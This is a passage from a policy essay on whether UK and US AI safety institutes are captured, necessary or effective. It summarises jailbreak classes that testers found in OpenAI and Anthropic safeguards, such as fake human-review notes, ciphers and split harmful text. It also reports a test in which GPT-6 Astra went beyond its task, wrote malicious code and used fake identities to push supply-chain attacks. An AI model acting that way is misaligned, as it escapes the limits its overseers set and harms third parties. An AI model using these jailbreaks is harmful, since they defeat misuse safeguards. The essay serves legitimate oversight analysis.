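Dependence on developers would probably affect an institute's public statements more than whether problems get fixed. A tester who avoids embarrassing a developer in print can still be blunt with its engineers, and the developer has good reason to want the details. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the institutes as a "bridge" between science and policy, needed because companies' own evaluations are not enough for proper oversight. Even a somewhat deferential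 outside tester could improve on those evaluations. The deference would mainly hurt readers of the published reports, including members of parliament and companies deciding whether to buy the product.

Like the Tony Blair Institute, Ritchie would have a separate regulator enforce the rules, with strict limits on what it and the safety institute could share with each other. The UK's safety institute already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators. Ritchie adds that the voluntary system can discourage candour too. Once an institute has told a developer about a new danger, the developer may be liable for negligence if it does nothing, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody look for dangers.

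The government's own plans can also put pressure on testers. In February 2025, the UK institute announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate military uses of AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry.

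In the same month, the department that then housed the institute signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic. The agreement covered both the use of Anthropic's model Claude in public services and security research with the institute, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The department was exploring uses for Claude while its own staff looked for faults in it. This is a real conflict of interest, although there is no public evidence that it changed a test result.

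### People who move between government and developers

Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the Bletchley Park summit and launched the UK institute, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then advised former ministers on new jobs, considered the post in September 2025. It found that Sunak had met Anthropic only in group settings, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

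The committee was more concerned that people could see the appointment as giving Anthropic unfair access and influence while governments were debating how to regulate AI. It advised that, for two years after leaving ministerial office, Sunak should not lobby the government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. Sunak left office in July 2024, so those limits ran out in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and members of parliament are separately banned from paid lobbying.

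The appointment is evidence of closeness between a developer and people who shaped British AI policy, but not of influence on the institute, because a former prime minister has no authority to change its test results. A stronger case would need records of how many of the institute's staff leave for developers, whether they had tested those developers' models, and how long they must wait before moving. Individual departures are weak evidence. *Reflections on AISI*, a staff member's warm farewell, announces a move to a new non-profit research organisation, but another leaver might well have gone to a developer for several times the salary.

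### When a test makes people less careful

A safety test can waste money by achieving nothing, but it can also leave people worse off than no test if they misunderstand it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 flaws and that each hospital using it would catch 60 through its own checks, leaving 40. An institute tests the model first, and the developer fixes 20 flaws. A hospital that keeps checking catches 60% of the remaining 80 and is left with 32. A hospital that stops checking because it thinks the government has approved the model is left with all 80. If more than one hospital in six stops, the average hospital is left with more flaws than it would have been without the institute.

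The testing in this example is real and useful, so false reassurance is a separate charge from theatre and needs its own evidence. Developers might advertise a government test as approval, buyers might drop their own checks because of it, or ministers might cite the institute as a reason not to legislate.

The institutes have given developers little to advertise. The UK institute says its goal is "not to designate any system as 'safe'", as the Ada Lovelace Institute study notes. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 make the companies look cooperative, but by describing the flaws that testers found. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister said that testing was not enough and that countries must strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

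The British public doesn't seem to feel protected either. Ritchie cites a poll from early 2025 in which 78% of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI, and one from 2026 in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Neither poll included a question about the institute, and demand for laws might have been higher without it. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that testing has made the public complacent.

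There is more reason to worry about false reassurance among policymakers. Ritchie reports, and rejects, an argument that Britain needs no rules for AI models because the institute already provides that protection. Anyone persuaded by it would be treating an advisory body as a substitute for one that can enforce rules. Ritchie doesn't name anyone who makes the argument. Evidence that ministers or developers had used it to defeat or delay a bill would support the charge of false reassurance more strongly than anything now public.

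## The charge that the institutes are unnecessary or captured by an ideology

Some critics, mostly American conservatives and free-market writers, think the institutes already do too much, whereas those who call testing theatre want governments to do more about AI. Their main target has been the American institute. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established that institute in law. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, spoke against the bill. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that shields them from competition (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). The committee passed the bill on 31 July, according to the technology news site IT Brew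 (2024), but Congress did not enact it.

The case against the institutes is strongest when it rests on four premises: the catastrophic risks are speculative; the institutes recruit from one intellectual movement and its funders, who therefore decide what the institutes study; voluntary tests will become a licensing requirement that favours large companies; and existing agencies, liability law and markets can handle whatever dangers are real. Few critics defend all four. The last matters most, because an institute could be unnecessary even if the dangers were real and its staff impartial.

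### Whether the dangers are speculative

Cruz called the existential dangers "all theoretical", since nobody had seen AI do such damage. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the institute had strayed from its proper work by evaluating existential risk, and that NIST should go back to measurement science.

Most of the institutes' testing, however, concerns cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Cruz listed cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that Congress could guard against immediately. The Trump administration later told the US centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", citing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The two sides disagree more about how serious these dangers are than about which ones to test for.

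Evidence on cyber-attacks has grown since Cruz spoke. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was so good at developing attacks on software that the government saw it as a national security risk. The White House opposed the company's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, so his administration did not want to find that the earlier warnings were right. It accepted that the model had a dangerous ability, though that is still some way short of a catastrophe.

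The evidence for chemistry is more mixed. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the US centre. The answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models got roughly half the questions right, and the best about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This is a weakness in their safeguards, but a beginner with a correct answer about one step of a synthesis would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the other steps.

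A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that a small chance of disaster justifies a permanent body. Whether it does depends on the numbers. In the invented example of the network warning, a perfect test was worth 8 when officials put the chance of a dangerous model at 20%. At 1%, officials without a test would stay silent, with an expected loss of 1. The test would cut that loss to 0.4, so it would be worth only 0.6. On the other hand, the US centre costs only $10 million a year, which it would recoup by cutting the annual chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.01 percentage points. But nobody can measure so small a change, and the same reasoning would justify a modest budget against almost any imaginable disaster. Sceptics have a stronger case when they ask for evidence that models have the feared abilities, but the need for that evidence is a reason to run tests.

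### Where the staff come from

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some prioritize preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. Critics say the movement and its wealthy donors have had too much influence over AI policy, and two disputes at NIST extended this criticism to the US institute.

The first came in December 2023, a month after the government announced the institute, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about it. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reports that they complained about a lack of transparency and about NIST's failure to announce a competition for research grants. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the AI industry and to effective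 altruism. Two months later several of the committee's members, including Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, signed a request for more money, announced in Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), so they were not trying to close the institute.

The second dispute concerned Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with ties to effective altruism. In March 2024 two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They said the Commerce Department had rushed the hiring and staff feared for the institute's objectivity. No NIST employee made the complaint under their own name. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons that the president had assigned to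 NIST. Kaushik also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to measuring things that exist and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

The department appointed Christiano the following month. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, cites his doctorate in computer science and his leadership of a research team at OpenAI. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started the testing project that became METR.

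That record is relevant to whether Christiano could design a good test, but his beliefs do not make a test wrong. If an institute reports that a model can break into a network, the validity of the result depends on the tasks, the scoring and the comparison with human experts, and a tester with a different philosophy can repeat the test. Beliefs matter more when an institute chooses what to test. It could run fifty flawless tests of what models know about viruses and none of how well they defraud pensioners, and repeating those tests would not reveal the gap. Influence by a movement would therefore show up in research priorities, grants and hiring, so the House members' request for open competition was sensible whatever anybody thought of effective altruism.

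Critics also disagree about which ideology captured the institute. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI governance at a crossroads* describes the old institute as full of technical talent but "dominated by woke ideologies". The critics of effective altruism in VentureBeat make nearly the opposite complaint, that its followers neglect bias and misinformation. Cruz blamed a third group. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, he told colleagues that "White House political officials and members of big tech" ran the institute. The institute may have employed people from all three groups, but they could not all have controlled it. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington national security think tank, argues more carefully that NIST's standards are useful because people of all parties trust them, and that an "increasingly politicized" institute could damage that trust even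 if its science were good.

The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test of whether effective altruism had set the agenda. The new officials were hostile to talk of existential risk and could have dropped the work on weapons and cyber-attacks, but they kept it. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the government itself had chosen chemistry as the subject of its first joint benchmark with the company. So these subjects appeal to people well outside the movement, though this does not settle whether the old institute hired or awarded grants fairly.

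A similar dispute over a person's background followed in 2026, under the new management, when Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was removed after four days as the centre's director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), officials say only that the Commerce Department had decided to go in another direction. A recent job at a developer is a better reason for concern than membership of a movement, because the centre tests that developer's products. But many people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that make them, and a rule against hiring them would leave the centre less able to find flaws. The centre could instead keep new recruits from working on their former employer's models.

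### From a voluntary test to a licence

The fear about licences is based on fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing a model for an official test takes $2 million of staff time. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The small company can skip the test while it is voluntary. But large customers might begin to ask for it, a government department might write it into contracts, and eventually a legislature might make it a condition of sale. Large companies would then be protected from smaller competitors, even if no official intended it.

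*Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, called licensing a "regulatory moat" around companies such as OpenAI, but it was about licences, not a testing body. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) extended the charge to the institute after leading AI companies asked Congress to establish the institute in law. The article is right that the executive created the institute without a statute. Its claim that Congress had never appropriated money for the institute is doubtful, since the Senate majority leader had announced up to $10 million for it that March.

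Large companies did want the institute to last. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the 2024 bill. A company might support such a bill to burden its rivals, though this one provided for voluntary guidelines. A company might also prefer one federal tester to many state ones, or want the public to trust its products.

So far the burden of testing has fallen on established companies. The US centre has testing agreements with five large developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. The UK institute chooses models to test based on their expected abilities. A ten-person firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model plays no part in this testing. The burden would shift toward small companies if they learned to train very capable models cheaply,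 or if governments lowered the threshold for testing.

In the US, that threshold is now secret. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

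Lawyers were less sure that things would stop there. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised clients that the framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight", and that developers should consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. A company that does so has begun to treat a voluntary step as normal. The choice of partners also raises a problem of fairness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a powerful model is very valuable to the businesses that get it, and without published criteria a small bank cannot show that it qualifies.

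Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models altogether, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. The White House says it first threatened controls after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, says the trigger was a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported to the government. The administration lifted the controls by the end of June, according to the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026).

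This episode justifies the critics' worry about arbitrary power over AI, but the power came from export law, which the US centre does not administer. Abolishing the centre would not have removed that power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's "ad hoc approach" to vetting models for lacking due process and congressional oversight. It wanted the government to give public reasons for any restriction and let companies appeal. A tester that publishes its methods could help a company do so.

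Some opponents of licensing even see the centre as an alternative to it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, for example, argues that licensing would harm the industry and instead recommends NIST's voluntary guidelines and the centre's agreements with developers.

### Agencies, courts and markets

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that the US needs no special agency for AI. R Street's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes Thierer as writing that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution and "does not need a Department of AI now". In testimony to Congress in March 2024, Thierer asked for a national framework modelled on lawmakers' approach to the internet in the 1990s. Americans for Prosperity named four federal bodies that had already promised to apply their existing laws to AI: the Justice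 Department and the agencies that police unfair trade practices, consumer finance and discrimination at work.

Those bodies can deal with a chatbot that deceives customers or hiring software that discriminates, but they don't test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. Liability law can work without officials foreseeing a harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Victims of an attack would also have to prove that the model contributed to it. Markets also give companies too little incentive, since few customers choose a chatbot for safeguards that protect strangers.

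Private firms can build tests, as Scale AI did. The company says it contributed the capacity to make good evaluations, while the government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. A private firm could do all this alone, but someone would have to pay for it, and the most likely customers are the developers.

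These replies do not answer a narrower version of the argument, that the state needs people who can test models but they could work in an existing agency. The order of June 2026 partly takes this approach. It gives the decisions about cyber tests to the NSA and has officials consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The NSA has classified intelligence and far greater expertise in computer attacks. In August its deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

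The drawback of giving this role to the NSA is secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. A civilian institute is easier to open to scrutiny, but this openness is not guaranteed, since the administration halted the US centre's reports.

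Thierer's own position also leaves room for the centre. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he recommended in September 2025 that Congress override state rules on frontier models and create a standing working group headed by NIST and the centre. He opposes a new regulator, which is compatible with supporting a technical body that advises and measures.

### What the Trump administration kept

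Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that officials had "for far too long" used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, and the new mission kept its central task of testing models by agreement with developers. Lutnick said the centre would also be industry's main point of contact in government, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and help to secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

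In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Events over the next year supported this view. The centre went on testing and signed up more developers, although many had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration, as Axios noted in May 2026. Members of Congress from the president's party also tried to make the centre permanent. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a new attempt to authorise it by Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. In June a draft bill on the House Science Committee Republicans' website (2026) would have established a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

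This is good evidence against the claim that governments have no use for such testing. The administration distrusted its predecessor's motives, had promised to remove burdens on industry, and could have closed the centre, yet it wanted more testing when a model alarmed it. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from the centrist think tank Brookings, had urged the administration in 2025 to continue the institute's technical work, and to that extent it did.

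It is weaker evidence that the centre itself is necessary. An administration that valued the centre highly would probably have given it more than $10 million a year and a permanent director. The administration also gave the most sensitive new task to the NSA. Governments also keep small offices for reasons that have little to do with safety, and Lutnick gave some in his statement, such as resisting foreign regulation and beating foreign competitors.

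### The tests of Chinese models

Eleven days before Lutnick's announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) had asked him to expand the institute's role in countering the threat from Chinese AI. The centre later published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sen. Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) credits it with revealing significant security vulnerabilities in them and publicly comparing Chinese and American models. Budd, a Republican, thought this would help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

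The objection that such evaluations serve trade policy has some circumstantial support. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, the centre's mission includes assessing international competition in AI, and the department said the centre would work regularly with the bureau that runs export controls. But a motive does not make a result false, any more than Christiano's beliefs did, and users of a Chinese model need to know about its flaws whoever finds them.

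The comparison could still be biased even if every number were correct. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, whereas the developers of many American models run filters between the model and the customer. If a tester attacked an unfiltered Chinese model and a filtered American product, the Chinese one would look less secure even if the underlying models were equally easy to manipulate. A fair comparison would include downloadable American models or report results with and without filters. Outsiders can check more of the results for DeepSeek than for most American models, because they can run the same attacks on the same files without permission.

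Selective publication is harder to correct. The joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared a month after the administration halted the centre's reports. The UK institute's involvement makes a purely American commercial motive less likely. But if the centre publishes its findings on Chinese models and keeps those on American models private, buyers will learn which Chinese products have flaws and have no way to tell whether the American alternatives share them.

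## Whether testing has made released models safer

British officials have published more about what the UK institute does than about what its tests have changed. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the department's top civil servant credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, securing access agreements with the major developers, and building Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations. The department also lists the institute's first report on trends in AI among the year's key achievements. The department's performance report gives no number for vulnerabilities found or fixed. Its only indicator for "technology you can trust", the goal that covers the institute, is the share of adults who recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which tests for weapons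 and cyber-attack risks could hardly affect.

Narayan (2026), a minister, said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question in March, that the institute's testing had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed them before release. The question was about how the institute learns of AI incidents in critical infrastructure, and the answer gives no count or example. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, wrote in 2025 of "dozens of vulnerabilities" from its work on biological safeguards with the same two companies. He also credited a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan with finding 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The dozens are probably distinct weaknesses and the 62,000 successful attacks, so the two figures can't meaningfully be added.

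### What the developers repaired

Almost everything publicly known about individual flaws comes from two posts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's account of its own work with the two bodies. Several of the flaws were universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

| Kind of flaw | Who found it | Repair, by the developer's account | Retest the developer describes |
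|---|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computers it was using and pose as the user on websites | US centre | OpenAI fixed both within one business day | None |
| Universal jailbreaks against the models that monitor users' requests | UK institute | OpenAI strengthened the monitors | OpenAI measured the monitors against the same attacks, and the institute kept attacking |
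| Product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering a check | UK institute | OpenAI changed the settings | Repeated rounds of testing, with no separate result for this flaw |
| False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the text, that got past Anthropic's filters | US and UK testers | Anthropic patched the flaw | None for this flaw |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation | US and UK testers | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | None for this flaw |
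| Ciphers and swapped characters | US and UK testers | Anthropic improved its detection | None for this flaw |
| Harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces | US and UK testers | Anthropic improved its filters | None for this flaw |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined from a weaker one | US and UK testers | Anthropic was still using it to improve its safeguards | None for this flaw |

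The table does not cover all of the UK institute's reports to OpenAI. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its filters further.

Only the developers have said that the repairs work. NIST's statement about security improvements at the two companies cites the same two posts, so it is not independent confirmation. The descriptions also vary in how much they claim. Anthropic states plainly that it patched the false-note trick. "Targeted improvements" against split text could mean anything from complete protection to slightly fewer successful attacks. On ciphers, Anthropic claims that its filters can now block disguised requests whatever the encoding, but gives no test result to support this.

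A filter needs retesting after a repair because a filter trained on one attack may learn the wording of that attack and miss variations of it. Anthropic gave government testers each new version of its filters, so the testers probably tried the old attacks again, but the company does not report whether those attacks still worked.

The best evidence that repairs held comes from the UK institute's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak of the full system was still possible, but finding one required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings.

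Those warnings matter because an attacker usually has to fail many times before succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. Someone who needs 100 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of keeping the account that long. OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's testers. An attacker could open many accounts, so bans slow an attack more than they prevent it.

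This is a judgement by outside experts after repeated attacks, which makes it much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has fixed something. However, OpenAI published it without figures for the start and end of the work. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed both companies' posts when they appeared and directed readers to them, so it presumably did not dispute what OpenAI wrote. Government testing probably led to real repairs in ChatGPT Agent, in the safeguards around GPT-5 and in the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It is much less clear how much harder those repairs made the systems to attack.

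### Flaws that only the institute found

The UK institute's attacks were only part of the testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI also describes more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, along with work by other outside partners. Other testers probably found some of the flaws on the institute's list too.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method also works on lists of flaws. Suppose an institute finds 20 flaws in a model's safeguards, the developer's own team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 38 flaws, 8 of which only the institute found.

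The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws there are in total. The institute found 12 of the developer's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it finds 40% of flaws in general, and it found 20, the total must be 50:

20 × 30 / 12 = 50

On this estimate, there are 12 flaws that neither team has found. The institute's work raised the share of flaws the developer knows about from 60% to 76%.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so that the institute is just as likely to find a flaw the developer missed as one the developer found. This is often false because some flaws are easy for anyone to find. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. The developer finds 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. The institute finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 20. On average, both teams will find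 about 12 of the same flaws, 11 easy and one hard. These are the same three numbers as before, so the formula still gives 50 flaws, which implies that the teams missed 12 when they actually missed 62.

The formula instead overestimates the total if the teams look in different places. Testers who use a developer's record of known vulnerabilities, such as the one Anthropic shared, to avoid repeating old work will find few of the flaws on the developer's list. If lists of 20 and 30 flaws had only 2 in common, the formula would give a total of 300, most of which might not exist. The number of flaws found only by the institute would rise from 8 to 18, even if its staff were no better at their jobs. The number of unique findings therefore depends partly on how the two teams share information.

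The method also assumes that the set of flaws stays the same during both searches, but OpenAI was repairing its safeguards while the UK institute tested them. A real count would also depend on how someone decided whether two reports described the same flaw. Anthropic treated one jailbreak as a symptom of a class of weaknesses, which someone defining flaws more narrowly might count as ten.

Even a perfect count would not settle how much credit the institute deserves. If an academic group had independently found 3 of the 8 flaws, only 5 would be unique to the institute. The institute would also deserve some credit for any of the 12 shared flaws that it reported first, if customers got the repair sooner. Neither company's post gives the size of the overlap or the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot do even this rough calculation for a real model.

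### Whether a finding has held back a release

There is no documented case of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding. Several events in 2026 could be mistaken for one.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found behaviour that might have justified a delay. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but it sometimes also attacked software projects outside the task. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model usually wrote malicious code for an outside project, then created fake identities to submit the code for human review. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared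 with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The projects were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

OpenAI went ahead with the release. Its safety document for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has sections on the UK institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. The decision to release may have been reasonable, because the testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. When the institute told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, full attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Customers can write plainer instructions themselves, so publishing that result may reduce risk without any action by OpenAI.

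On 28 September, the day the institute published its findings, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both the findings and the delay concerned models exceeding their instructions, but OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led to the delay, according to Thomas Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Three days earlier, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the companies' new models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them, the institute had no finding that could have delayed it.

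Anthropic announced a delay of its own two months later. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw models in June 2026, but neither of the reported triggers was an institute's finding.

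An institute's warning could still have contributed to one of these decisions in private. A company might prefer to credit its own staff, since a delay prompted by outsiders suggests that its own testing failed. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institutes with finding flaws in products already on sale, which is at least as embarrassing. If findings from the institutes' dozens of evaluations often delayed releases, at least one case would probably have become public by now. The lack of a public case supports critics who doubt that voluntary testing can stop a dangerous model, but it would also be expected if developers could fix every serious flaw in time.

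### The 40-fold difference between two models

Another measure of progress is how hard a model's safeguards as a whole are to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. The expert needed only 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. But the expert succeeded both times, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

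Some press coverage got the interval wrong. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that breaking in took 40 times longer "than two years ago". Two years is the period of testing that the institute was summarising, not the gap between the two models it compared. The mistake also presents that comparison as a trend across all models, which two models are too few to establish. If the effort rose 40-fold every six months, a 10-minute attack would take about 49 years of continuous work two years later.

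Progress was also much slower outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some systems the institute tested in 2025. A successful jailbreak does not guarantee an answer that is correct or that a novice could use.

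There is only weak evidence that the institute's testing produced the 40-fold gain, and the institute does not claim that it did in the trends report. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced these results and added that the UK had played a key role in fixing vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use.

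It attributes the progress instead to companies adding layers of protection. Its examples are a method that OpenAI uses to train models to refuse, Anthropic's filters, and greater effort to find and repair universal jailbreaks. Government testers contributed to that last effort, alongside company staff, academics and members of the public rewarded for reporting flaws. Davies likewise credits targeted investment by companies. This is fairly persuasive because Davies is at the institute and would have had reason to claim some of the credit for it.

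The report also gives a reason to reject another explanation, that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public contest to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Companies have to decide to spend money on safeguards, and an institute might influence that decision, but they had other reasons to spend it. OpenAI and Anthropic both address biological misuse in their own policies, and the report notes that it may be easier to defend against than other misuse because fewer people have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions.

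To separate the institute's influence from these other causes, one would want to compare similar models that it had and had not tested, or at least to know what it reported to each developer and when. The report names neither of the two models. If they came from different companies, some of the 40-fold gap may reflect a lasting difference between those companies, since the institute found wide gaps even between models released at about the same time. The institute also tested the systems that fell to basic jailbreaks, which shows that testing alone is not enough. It found those systems weak where their developers had invested little in defending them.

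The benefit of stronger safeguards is also temporary. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. In late 2025, the institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Repairs that an institute prompts in a closed model can therefore protect people from a dangerous ability for about that long. This gives governments and businesses time to prepare before an equally capable model becomes available without effective safeguards.

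Newer figures are hard to find. The AI Security Institute published several studies of attacks and defences in 2026, but none of the red-team posts it had listed by late November announces a new measurement of expert hours. In February it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work may therefore be a poor guide to how hard an attack is now, since an attacker with such a tool would mainly need computing time. However, automated searches generally make many attempts, so a developer could still stop an attack by watching for repeated failures and banning the accounts behind them, even if its filters would eventually let the attack through.

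## Whether tests are timely and sound

To prompt useful repairs before a model's release, an institute needs early access to the model and tests that measure the right things. Critics complain that the institutes get models late and on terms that developers set. This was a fair complaint about the UK institute in early 2024 but became less so over the next two years, until access broke down for several weeks in autumn 2026.

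### The record of access

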